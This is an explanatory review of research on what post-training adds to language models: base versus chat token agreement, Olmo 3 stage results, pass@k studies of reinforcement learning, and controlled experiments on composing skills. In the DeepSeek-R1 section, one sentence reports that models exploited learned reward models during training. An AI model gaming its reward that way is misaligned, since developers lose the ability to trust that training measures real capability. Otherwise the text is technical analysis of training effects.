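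The researchers also had the chat version of the small Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each token the chat version chose. The chosen token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which set the tone of a reply and convey little factual information.

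These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model predicted each token from the chat model's answer up to that point rather than from its own earlier output. Even so, its first choice would differ from the chat model's about 45 times in a 200-token answer. If the base model were writing the answer itself, a different word early on could lead to a different answer.

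### The elicitation view

By 2025, post-training had become much heavier than in any of these experiments. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The Alignment Ceiling* and worked on Olmo 3, argues that it still mostly draws out what is already in the base model. He calls this the elicitation interpretation in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. One of his examples is OLMoE Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute. Between its first and second versions, its average score on the institute's tests rose from 35 to 48, although most of the pre-training stayed the same.

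This shows that post-training can change scores a lot, but it doesn't show that the model already had the ability, because teaching it new skills after pre-training would produce the same rise. Lambert also counts mid-training as part of post-training, so the 13 points may come partly from further text prediction on better data.

Lambert's other argument is that RL needs so few examples that it must be strengthening behaviour that pre-training had already produced. Developers once tried to teach models maths with as many as 14.3 million supervised examples, and RL on a few thousand problems now gives much better results. But a few thousand problems can provide a lot of training. With 5,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and ten passes through the set, the model learns from 800,000 scored attempts, many of them thousands of tokens long.

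Lambert doesn't accept the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, though his own view resembles it. He thinks a few thousand examples can improve a model's results on tests that mostly reward a good chat style, but that these gains often don't carry over to harder tasks. By contrast, base models trained with RL on maths problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He doesn't consider that change superficial, even if the underlying abilities were already latent in the base model. He also concedes that post-training can teach new skills, but that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

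### What light training leaves out

Light training falls short on maths and code. Lin and colleagues found that both their prompted base models and the open chat models they tested did worse than OpenAI's models on these tasks, and they suggest that developers may still need to train models for them.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) describes a more controlled test. The researchers trained one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 general, chatbot-style examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school maths problems or questions that take several steps to answer. The copies trained on a specific task did far better at it than the copy trained on LIMA's examples.

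This counts against the strong claim that a model only needs to learn an assistant's format, but less against elicitation in general. A model trained on a thousand worked solutions may learn to do maths, or it may learn that a maths question calls for careful working, which it could already produce. The test questions also resembled the training questions. Sampling the base model many times can help distinguish these explanations.

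### Olmo 3 before and after

Ettinger and colleagues publish test results after every stage of a modern training recipe. They report that Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, improved after instruction tuning, again after DPO, and again after RL. The 32-billion-parameter model was still improving with RL when they released it. They continued the run for another 21 days on 224 chips, and the result, Olmo 3.1 Think, was better still.

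Their results also allow a comparison with OLMo 2, the previous generation, at the same size:

| Test | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH), base model | 31.0 | 43.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH), finished model | 49.2 | 96.2 |
| Trivia (Jeopardy), base model | 79.1 | 75.3 |
| Factual recall (PopQA), finished model | 37.2 | 30.9 |

The base and finished models took different sets of tests under different conditions, so comparisons across a row of the table are more reliable than comparisons down a column. In maths, the newer base model leads by about 13 points and the newer finished model (3.1 Think) by 47. On questions of fact, the newer model scores somewhat lower than the older one, both before and after post-training. The factual results fit the idea that factual knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, and the maths results suggest that a base model's maths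 score is a much weaker predictor of how good the finished model will be.

Two other differences could explain part of the maths result. The finished Olmo 3 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it uses more computation on each question than the finished OLMo 2, which is an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Olmo 3's mid-training data also contained reasoning, which may have prepared the base model for post-training better than its score of 43.8 suggests.

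*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of the changed weights. The researchers reran the 7-billion-parameter Think models with an empty reasoning section already inserted, which forced them to answer directly. They also studied versions of Olmo 3 that go straight from the base model to RL, skipping instruction tuning and DPO. Releases like Olmo 3 let researchers examine the effect of one stage at a time, which the InstructGPT results allowed only roughly.

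### Base models that have already seen instructions

All of these comparisons use the base model as the "before". For GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, the base model was roughly a model that had learned to predict ordinary text, but that is no longer true of models like Olmo 3.

To measure how much the instructions and written-out reasoning in their mid-training data changed the base model, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice on 100 billion tokens, once with this material and once without. Including it raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its maths score from 43.1 to 48.7, and every other category improved too. In a shorter trial, adding synthetic reasoning data to web text raised the score on a set of school maths problems from 18.4 to 26.8 and on a programming test from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge from 55.2 to 53.7.

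Formatting alone can also change a base model's score. In another trial, the researchers added instruction data containing the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. The model then produced these markers in its answers, the grading program could no longer read those answers properly, and the score on the school maths problems fell to 0. When the same layout used ordinary text instead of the markers, the model scored 46. Someone who saw only the 0 might conclude that the model couldn't do arithmetic and credit post-training with teaching it.

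Other developers appear to have gone further. In his talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pre-training at Arcee AI, says that Nvidia's pre-training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra include three categories of material normally used for instruction tuning, on his reading of the technical report. He says Microsoft took the opposite approach with MAI-Thinking-1, using no synthetic data and no text from other language models. But he puts its share of web text at only 15%, compared with roughly 85% for GPT-3, because code and science take up more of the mix, though the categories for the two models may not match exactly. Even without any instruction data, then, a base model can be very different from one trained mostly on web pages.

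One reason Singh gives for the change is that it makes the start of post-training less abrupt. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If conversations first appear late in training, the model may send too many of them to the same few experts. He suggests distinguishing the stages less by name and more by whether a model is learning from text it has been given or from its own attempts.

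LIMA's experiment would therefore be harder to interpret on a current base model. If 1,000 examples turned that model into a good assistant, it might already have learned to follow instructions from instruction data in mid-training, so the result would be weak evidence of what it had learned from predicting web text. Reasoning is similar, because if a model trained with RL wrote the worked solutions in the mid-training data, the new model learns some of what RL taught the first one by predicting those solutions. In a before-and-after test, a skill that came from RL on another model then looks like a result of pre-training.

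Some base models have also trained on test questions. Ettinger and colleagues found entire test or validation sets in public training collections, including FLAN. When they removed this material, scores fell substantially on some tests, including SQuAD and DROP, though part of the fall may come from losing legitimate practice questions. Scores on the school maths problems were higher with the cleaned data.

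Researchers can avoid much of this with Olmo 3 by starting from a version saved before mid-training, which the Allen Institute also released. This isn't possible for every model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba released no base model for its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

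## Repeated sampling as a test of what reinforcement learning adds

Instruction tuning usually comes between pre-training and RL, which makes it hard to tell what RL contributes. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that step and applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described the work in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), covers the same training.

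A program scored every attempt, giving one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another of equal weight for putting the reasoning in a marked section before the answer. The researchers avoided learned reward models because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs. On AIME 2024, 30 hard problems from an American school competition, the score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers per problem raised it to 86.7%.

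The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model began using hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem, trying other approaches and rechecking its work. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and length both jumped. Some of the improvement therefore comes from more computation per answer, since one long attempt that includes checks can replace several short ones.

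RL without worked examples can greatly improve a model, but the AIME scores don't show whether the ability was new. The base model's 15.6% could mean that it solved most of the problems occasionally or that it always solved the same few. Distinguishing these cases requires pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts.

### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on this measure. For maths, they used Qwen 2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and versions of these that other groups had trained with RL. The six maths tests ranged from school problems to AIME. They also tested models for programming and for maths problems with pictures, which had been instruction-tuned or distilled before RL.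 They drew up to 128 answers per problem on some tests and up to 1,024 on the hardest.

With one attempt, the RL models did better on every test. The gap narrowed with more attempts, and the base models overtook the RL models somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The scores are percentages:

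| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. So RL could be useful without narrowing the model much, but further training on the same small set of problems narrowed it more.

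The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, and the scores on new problems ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% with one attempt and from 67.0% to 69.7% with 256. With 256 attempts, three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. If the choice matters as little for larger models, developers who differ only in their RL algorithm should end up with similar models.

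### Rare successes made reliable

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally, but adds no fundamentally new ones. In an invented example, a base model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and a 2% chance for each problem in the other half. RL raises the first chance to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The expected share of problems solved then rises from 11% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from nearly 100% to about 61% with 256 attempts.

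The model can get worse at the second group without any direct penalty. With eight attempts per problem, as in their training runs, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails all eight about 85% of the time, so that problem usually contributes nothing to the update. But the other problems still change the weights, which can make the model even less likely to produce the rare solution.

The lists of solved problems fit this account. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including only one that the starting model did not solve.

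Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned the RL model's answers about the same probability as answers it would readily write itself. They checked this on only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results. Unlike the RL models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, so pass@k can detect an increase in coverage when there is one.

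### Lucky guesses

One objection is that some of the base model's successes after many samples are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model's answers are more varied than an RL model's, so it could gain more from luck.

To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school maths test GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them at least once by valid reasoning, and the RL model solved 25, 23 of them validly. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right when told to answer without working, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had a valid solution. The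 RL model solved six, four of them validly.

Many of the rare successes are therefore real. But the base model led by only four problems on the full AIME set, so a few lucky guesses could account for much of that lead. The curves looked similar on the 18 problems that were harder to guess, which weakens this explanation. Lucky guessing is less of a concern for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance.

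### What improves: planning or execution?

A model can get a maths problem wrong because it chooses the wrong approach or because it makes a mistake carrying out the right one. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They used RL to train instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on competition maths, then sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems.

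GPT-4.1-mini listed the essential steps in each reference solution. It scored planning by checking whether the model's attempt included all of those steps, and it scored execution by checking whether the steps were correct in the attempts that included them all. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems, but the larger models were much better at execution. RL improved execution at every model size and had a smaller effect on planning.

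The researchers found that irrelevant wording could decide whether a small model got an answer right. In one problem, it mattered whether the model had written "unit" or "block". RL reduced basic errors of arithmetic and logic but not errors about high-school maths, which suggests it made the model more consistent without teaching it much new maths.

RL also made the model less sensitive to the sampling temperature. Before RL, a high temperature hurt accuracy on easy problems and slightly helped on hard ones, but afterwards it made little difference. Comparing pass@k at one fixed temperature could therefore be misleading, so Qin and colleagues used the best temperature for each model. RL still didn't significantly increase the number of problems solved in 64 attempts. It helped most on test problems the model had already solved about 60% of the time.

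Most of these problems need only three or four steps, and the models could already plan most of the solutions, so planning had little room to improve. Qin and colleagues expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions. A language model also did the grading, though the researchers report that its judgements closely matched their own on a sample they read.

They did find conditions in which RL solved more problems. They trained a small transformer on an artificial task where it had to work out a hidden sequence of actions and then apply it. RL increased coverage slightly at first. The increase was larger when they removed misleading clues from the pre-training data, reduced the number of possible actions, or used four times as much RL data. So the limit they saw in maths doesn't necessarily apply to every task, although brute-force sampling works better on a task this small than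 it would on real maths.

### Longer and more varied training

Another reply is that the RL in these tests was too short or too narrow. In their 2025 work on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Nvidia researchers argued that longer training on a wider mix of tasks can let a model solve problems that its starting version could not.

RL runs can differ greatly in scale. Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run used about 460,000 attempts and went through its 2,000 problems almost 29 times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 questions and went through them fewer than two times. Training repeatedly on the same problems may narrow a model in ways that training on a broader set would not. Yue and colleagues also tested models from longer runs by other groups, but they leave open whether a model trained with much more RL could eventually overtake its base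 model.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), about another Nvidia model, reports a result that goes against that of Yue and colleagues. The researchers used RL to further train the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model that Yue's team had used as an example of distillation. They then drew 1,024 answers to each problem in LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test where guessing is unlikely to work. The RL model led the distilled model by about 10% at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024.

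The starting model might still catch up after more than 1,024 attempts, but Yue and colleagues usually saw it catch up well before that point. RL can therefore help a model solve more problems within a large but realistic number of attempts. The comparison doesn't show whether the amount of training, the choice of problems or something else was responsible.

### When reinforcement learning comes before instruction tuning

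In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggest that the order of the stages matters. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them maths, and saved versions along the way. They trained three copies of each version, one with RL alone, one on worked solutions alone, and one on worked solutions followed by RL on the same questions.

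After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL alone raised the score on GSM8K with one attempt from about 2% to 18%, and also raised pass@32 substantially. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone matched the standard sequence of supervised training on worked solutions followed by RL. In that sequence, the supervised training raised pass@32 considerably and the RL then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL on its own expands what a model can solve, and that the narrowing others have reported comes from the supervised stage before it.

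The results only partly support this. Yue and colleagues found narrowing in maths models trained with RL directly from the base model, so supervised tuning can't be the only cause, unless the pre-training data had already played the same role. The Nvidia result also conflicts with this, because RL increased coverage there after extensive supervised training.

Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, which is often too few for a base model to catch up. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it in 32 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 81%. This looks like an expansion of what the model can solve, but the original model would have had a 99% chance in 1,024 attempts. The two routes also ended with similar pass@32, so part of the contrast arises because supervised training, when it comes first, makes most of the gain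 in coverage and leaves less for RL to add.

The early results were also unstable. When RL started after 4 to 10 billion tokens of pre-training, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. In a failed run from 4 billion tokens, pass@32 got worse. On harder competition maths, RL alone still did worse than training on worked solutions and then RL. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters didn't close this gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths text to pre-training narrowed it considerably. The content of the pre-training data therefore affected how much RL could achieve more than model size did.

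RL alone left the average score on six tests of general abilities outside maths almost unchanged, while supervised training on the worked solutions lowered it by 4 to 8 points. The supervised runs used a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) 40 times higher than the RL runs, which may explain some of the drop. The supervised runs also used only maths solutions, so the result may not apply to instruction tuning on a broad mix of requests.

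Supervised training beat RL at 8 and 32 attempts when it used about 23 different solutions to each problem instead of one. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging supervised and RL updates at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method limited to one solution per problem and preserved the model's other abilities, though the score with one attempt was lower.

The model's earlier training may also matter for longer tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two instruction-tuned versions of a model, one with extra mid-training. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line, 20 steps of RL lowered pass@8 from 46.1% to 39.3% in the version without the extra mid-training, while the other version stayed at 45–46%. But the drop is only six tasks out of 89 in a single run, so chance could explain it.

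*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues from such findings that developers should judge a starting model by how well it does after further training, because a model that scores higher after supervised tuning can end up worse after the same RL.

### Why reliability can be a large gain

Someone who asks a question usually gets one answer. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the user needs 50 attempts on average to get a correct solution, and has to recognise it among the wrong ones. At 80%, the average is 1.25 attempts. Pass@256 is almost the same in both cases, at 99.4% and effectively 100%, but only the second model is much use to someone who can't check the answers. Taking the most common answer doesn't help the first model if it gives one particular wrong answer more than 2% of the time.

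Gains in per-step reliability also compound over long tasks. In the earlier 20-step example, a model that got each step right half the time completed the solution about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes it 36% of the time. The original model could already do each step, yet even 1,024 attempts would have had only about a 0.1% chance of producing one complete solution. The improvement therefore looks like a new ability when researchers test the whole task, even though tests of single steps would show only greater reliability.

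Even if Yue and colleagues are right, there is a lot of room for this kind of gain. Across their six algorithms, the RL model's score with one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. A developer could make a much better product by closing that gap, even if the model couldn't solve any new problems.

### Finite samples and unknown training data

A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so almost any model would eventually solve any problem given unlimited attempts. Pass@k therefore can't establish that a model is unable to solve a problem. Even after 1,024 failures, a success rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible. If the RL model fails on a problem that the base model solved, RL may have made correct solutions rarer without eliminating them. When only the RL model solves a problem, the base model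 might still have solved it with a few thousand more attempts.

The comparison can also be unequal when both models get the same number of attempts. If RL makes a model write longer answers, that model uses more computation per attempt. The prompt matters as well. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, while Bansal and colleagues gave theirs eight because the early versions couldn't reliably follow instructions.

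When the pre-training data is unknown, a base model's success is also weak evidence of where the ability came from. The model may have seen the problem or a similar one, or learned from text written by another model already trained with RL. DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the maths and code in the data had exposed the model to a large amount of written-out reasoning. The researchers think this helped the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

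Bansal and colleagues know what text their model was trained on, but general web text contains too many partial examples for them to tell which skills the model had already combined. To find out, researchers need artificial tasks in which they can withhold particular combinations.

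## Experiments that control what the model learned first

To trace where an ability came from, researchers control what the model learned before RL. They can pre-train a small model from scratch on text they have chosen, or they can take a finished model, teach it a few operations under meaningless names, and check whether RL leads it to combine them in ways it has never seen. Pre-training from scratch gives more control, but it limits most academic groups to models far smaller than commercial ones.

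### Which habits reinforcement learning strengthens

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with up to three collections of solved problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are short programs written by GPT-3.5, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are programs in a different layout, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. These formats are easy to tell apart, so the researchers could see which collection a model was imitating. They then ran RL on questions from GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers.

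A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections at first used a mixture of formats. Within one pass through the RL questions, it wrote almost only TinyGSM-style programs, and its accuracy rose most during this switch. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end, much as Yue and colleagues found with larger models.

The formula for RL with a penalty may explain why one format takes over. If RL can change how often the model uses each format but not its accuracy in each, then a format's average reward is its accuracy, and the formula multiplies the format's share by exp(accuracy/*β*). Zhao and colleagues used a *β* of 0.001, so a format that is just one percentage point more accurate than another gains on it by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. At a *β* of 0.01, the factor is only 2.7. When the researchers tried that value, the model kept some of its prose solutions, reached a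 similar pass@1, and held its pass@64 steady.

RL didn't always move a model to its more accurate format, however. One model had seen OpenMathInstruct1 four times in pre-training and used its format for 62% of answers before RL, against 28% for TinyGSM's. RL still moved it to TinyGSM's format, which was more accurate. A second model, pre-trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began the same RL recipe with similar proportions and was also more accurate in TinyGSM's format, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1's. It ended up less accurate than the first model and got worse late in training.

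The format a model settled on also depended on its size. A 1-billion-parameter model with the same pre-training data as the first small model settled on prose, although before RL it had used prose least often and had been more accurate in the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose.

RL also did more than choose a format. It improved even a small model pre-trained only on TinyGSM. RL on GSM8K alone also raised the 1-billion-parameter models' scores on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. The score rose from 33.4% to 43.8% for the model pre-trained on all three collections, but only from 4.8% to 9.6% for one whose solved problems all came from TinyGSM. The model with the larger gain had already been trained on similar problems, because OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems modelled on the same competition set.

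Every format in these experiments was in the pre-training data, so the experiments don't test whether RL can produce a method that was absent from it.

### Teaching f and g, then testing f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying the first and then the second turns "aabc" into "abc" and then "cba".

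To teach the model the functions, the researchers showed it each function's definition and collected its correct solutions. They then deleted the definitions and trained the model on about 116,000 of these solutions, so that it had to remember what each name meant. For RL, they divided the functions into two groups. They trained the model on nested pairs from one group, rewarding only the correct final string, and tested it on nested functions from the other group.

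RL on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but left it below 25% on pairs of nested functions and near zero on anything deeper. When the model practised only on pairs, RL raised its accuracy on three nested functions from about 5% to 30%, and on four from about 1% to 15%.

The gains held up under repeated sampling. On problems with five nested functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary maths tests can fail to reveal new skills because they mostly contain problems of this easier kind, on which the base model already does well given enough attempts.

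The errors changed as well. On problems with three nested functions, more than half of the starting model's answers left out the nesting, for example by evaluating only one function. After RL on pairs, none did, and the most common error was a mistake in evaluating one of the functions.

The starting model could already solve many pairs if it had enough attempts, so RL had successes to reward. The results therefore don't show that RL taught the model to combine two functions from scratch, as the title suggests. The improvement on deeper nests is stronger evidence of a new ability. Llama's training data also presumably included a lot of code with nested function calls, so RL may have taught it to apply a familiar idea to functions it had only just memorised.

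*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids that last problem by pre-training a model only on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After RL with a reward for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even when given many more attempts.

Yuan and colleagues also tried supervised training on the same pairs, repeatedly collecting the model's correct solutions and training it on them. This reached only 15% on new pairs, against 64% for RL, and never more than 2.6% on three functions. However, the supervised runs used a learning rate 20 times higher than the RL runs. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly found that training on the model's own successes helped early and then levelled off. Neither comparison shows what would happen if someone supplied good worked solutions to the combinations.

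Learning to nest functions also helped on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For a model that had already learned basic Countdown, RL on string functions that included nested pairs raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while RL on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that knew the string functions but had no training in basic Countdown failed completely.

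In other experiments too, practising skills separately was often not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed at problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same weakness and finds that RL on combined tasks improves the individual skills.

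*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues. The researchers ran RL directly on chains of three to five arithmetic sub-problems, so the reward did favour combining skills. The model improved substantially if it had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it had the skills for each part. Both results could be right if the models differed in how often they succeeded before RL.

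### Rotating and incrementing a string of digits

Anqi Qu of the University of Oxford deliberately varied this starting point in *Primitives and Paths*. The task uses strings of five digits and two operations. *F* moves the first digit to the end, and *G* adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Applying *F* and then *G* to 58214 gives 82145 and then 12145, whereas applying *G* first gives 88214 and then 82148. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including at least one *F* and one *G*.

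Qu used supervised training to teach copies of three small models different things before RL. Some copies learned only *F*, while others learned both operations separately. Some then also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. Every copy then went through 150 updates of the same RL, which gave a reward only if every intermediate string and the final answer were correct. The table shows pass@1, as a percentage, on 150 new combinations before and after RL. The results after RL are averages over three runs.

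| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| *F*, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| *F*, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| *F* and *G* | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| *F* and *G*, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| *F* and *G*, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

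After learning both operations, Qwen3-1.7B could do either one almost perfectly on its own. But in 64 attempts at each of the 150 combinations, 9,600 in all, it never got one right. A combination also requires the model to switch from one operation to the other and carry the intermediate string forward, which it had never practised. The arithmetic in the earlier 20-step example leaves this out, so it implies that a model that never fails at a single step should never fail at a combination.

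RL couldn't help because there were no successes to reward. Just a hundred worked combinations raised pass@1 to 6.4%, which gave RL successes to reward, and RL then raised it to 45.2%. Pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2% during RL, so the model also solved many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

With 300 combinations, supervised training brought pass@1 to 75.1% before RL started. RL then raised pass@1 to 98.8% and pass@64 from 89.3% to 100%. Someone who saw only the finished model might credit RL with teaching the combinations, although supervised training had already produced most of the final accuracy.

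### The Gemma exception

Gemma also learned both operations but solved none of the 150 test combinations in 64 attempts each. RL then raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so RL had a few successes to reinforce.

This is consistent with Gemma's score of zero on the test. If Gemma could solve 6 in 2,000 problems within 64 attempts, a random set of 150 problems would have about a 64% chance of including none that it could solve. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000 attempts. A developer who tested this model in the usual way could easily conclude that RL had no correct answers to reinforce.

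This explanation is still after the fact. Without the same count for the two Qwen models, we can't be sure that rare successes explained the difference, and with so few successes, luck matters. After RL, Gemma's pass@64 was 50.0%, barely above its pass@1. The trained models therefore solved each problem either nearly every time or almost never, and sampling more answers would have helped very little.

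### Missing skills and missing combinations

Qu proposes taking two measurements before RL. One is coverage, measured by sampling complete solutions. The other is how well the model carries out each component skill when the prompt specifies which operation to perform and on what. They suggest three regimes:

- **Amplification.** Coverage and component skills are both high. RL makes successful solutions more common, so pass@1 rises more than pass@k at large *k*. Qu places the results of Yue and colleagues here.
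- **Missing combination.** The model has the component skills but rarely produces a complete solution. RL can raise both pass@1 and pass@k if training includes some successes. Otherwise the model needs worked combinations, easier problems to start with, or rewards for intermediate steps.
- **Missing skill.** The model lacks at least one component, so supervised training or mid-training has to supply it before RL is likely to help.

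In Qu's results, coverage largely predicts whether a starting point improves with RL. All nine starting points with at least one observed success on the test improved. Of the nine with none, eight stayed at zero and only Gemma improved.

The test of component skills is less convincing. Models that had learned *F* and then seen 300 combinations used *G* correctly in some complete solutions, but scored about zero when asked for *G* alone. By Qu's measurements they lacked a skill, yet RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that measuring component skills improves on the prediction from coverage. Still, after the same 300 combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 75.1% of problems if it had learned *G* separately and 0.3% if it hadn't.

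Real tasks have no official list of component skills, and a problem may have several good solutions that use different skills. Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If a little help raises its success rate a lot, the model may have trouble putting the steps together.

### Tasks at the edge of competence

The difficulty of the RL problems can also determine whether coverage grows. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated word problems and measured their difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They pre-trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A program marked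 an answer correct only if every step was right, which largely excludes lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems in 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to improve. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems harder than those in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. They recommend training on problems that a model fails in one attempt but solves in many, and choosing new ones as the model improves.

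This helps reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of Yuan and colleagues. RL widened coverage when the test problems were hard enough to leave room for improvement and the training problems were easy enough for the model to solve some of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pre-training data covered a subject. They pre-trained models on problems of all lengths in one setting, such as a zoo, and on only two-operation problems in another. RL then used problems of every length from both settings equally. When the less familiar setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, RL did not improve performance there. At 1%, or about 100 million tokens, RL improved performance even on problems with 20 operations.

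They also compared mid-training with RL on a fixed computing budget, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On new problems of that length, using 80% of the budget for mid-training and 20% for RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, the models did best with most of the budget on RL. A combination of mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems, probably because mid-training supplied worked solutions that the model would otherwise have had to find by trial and error during RL.

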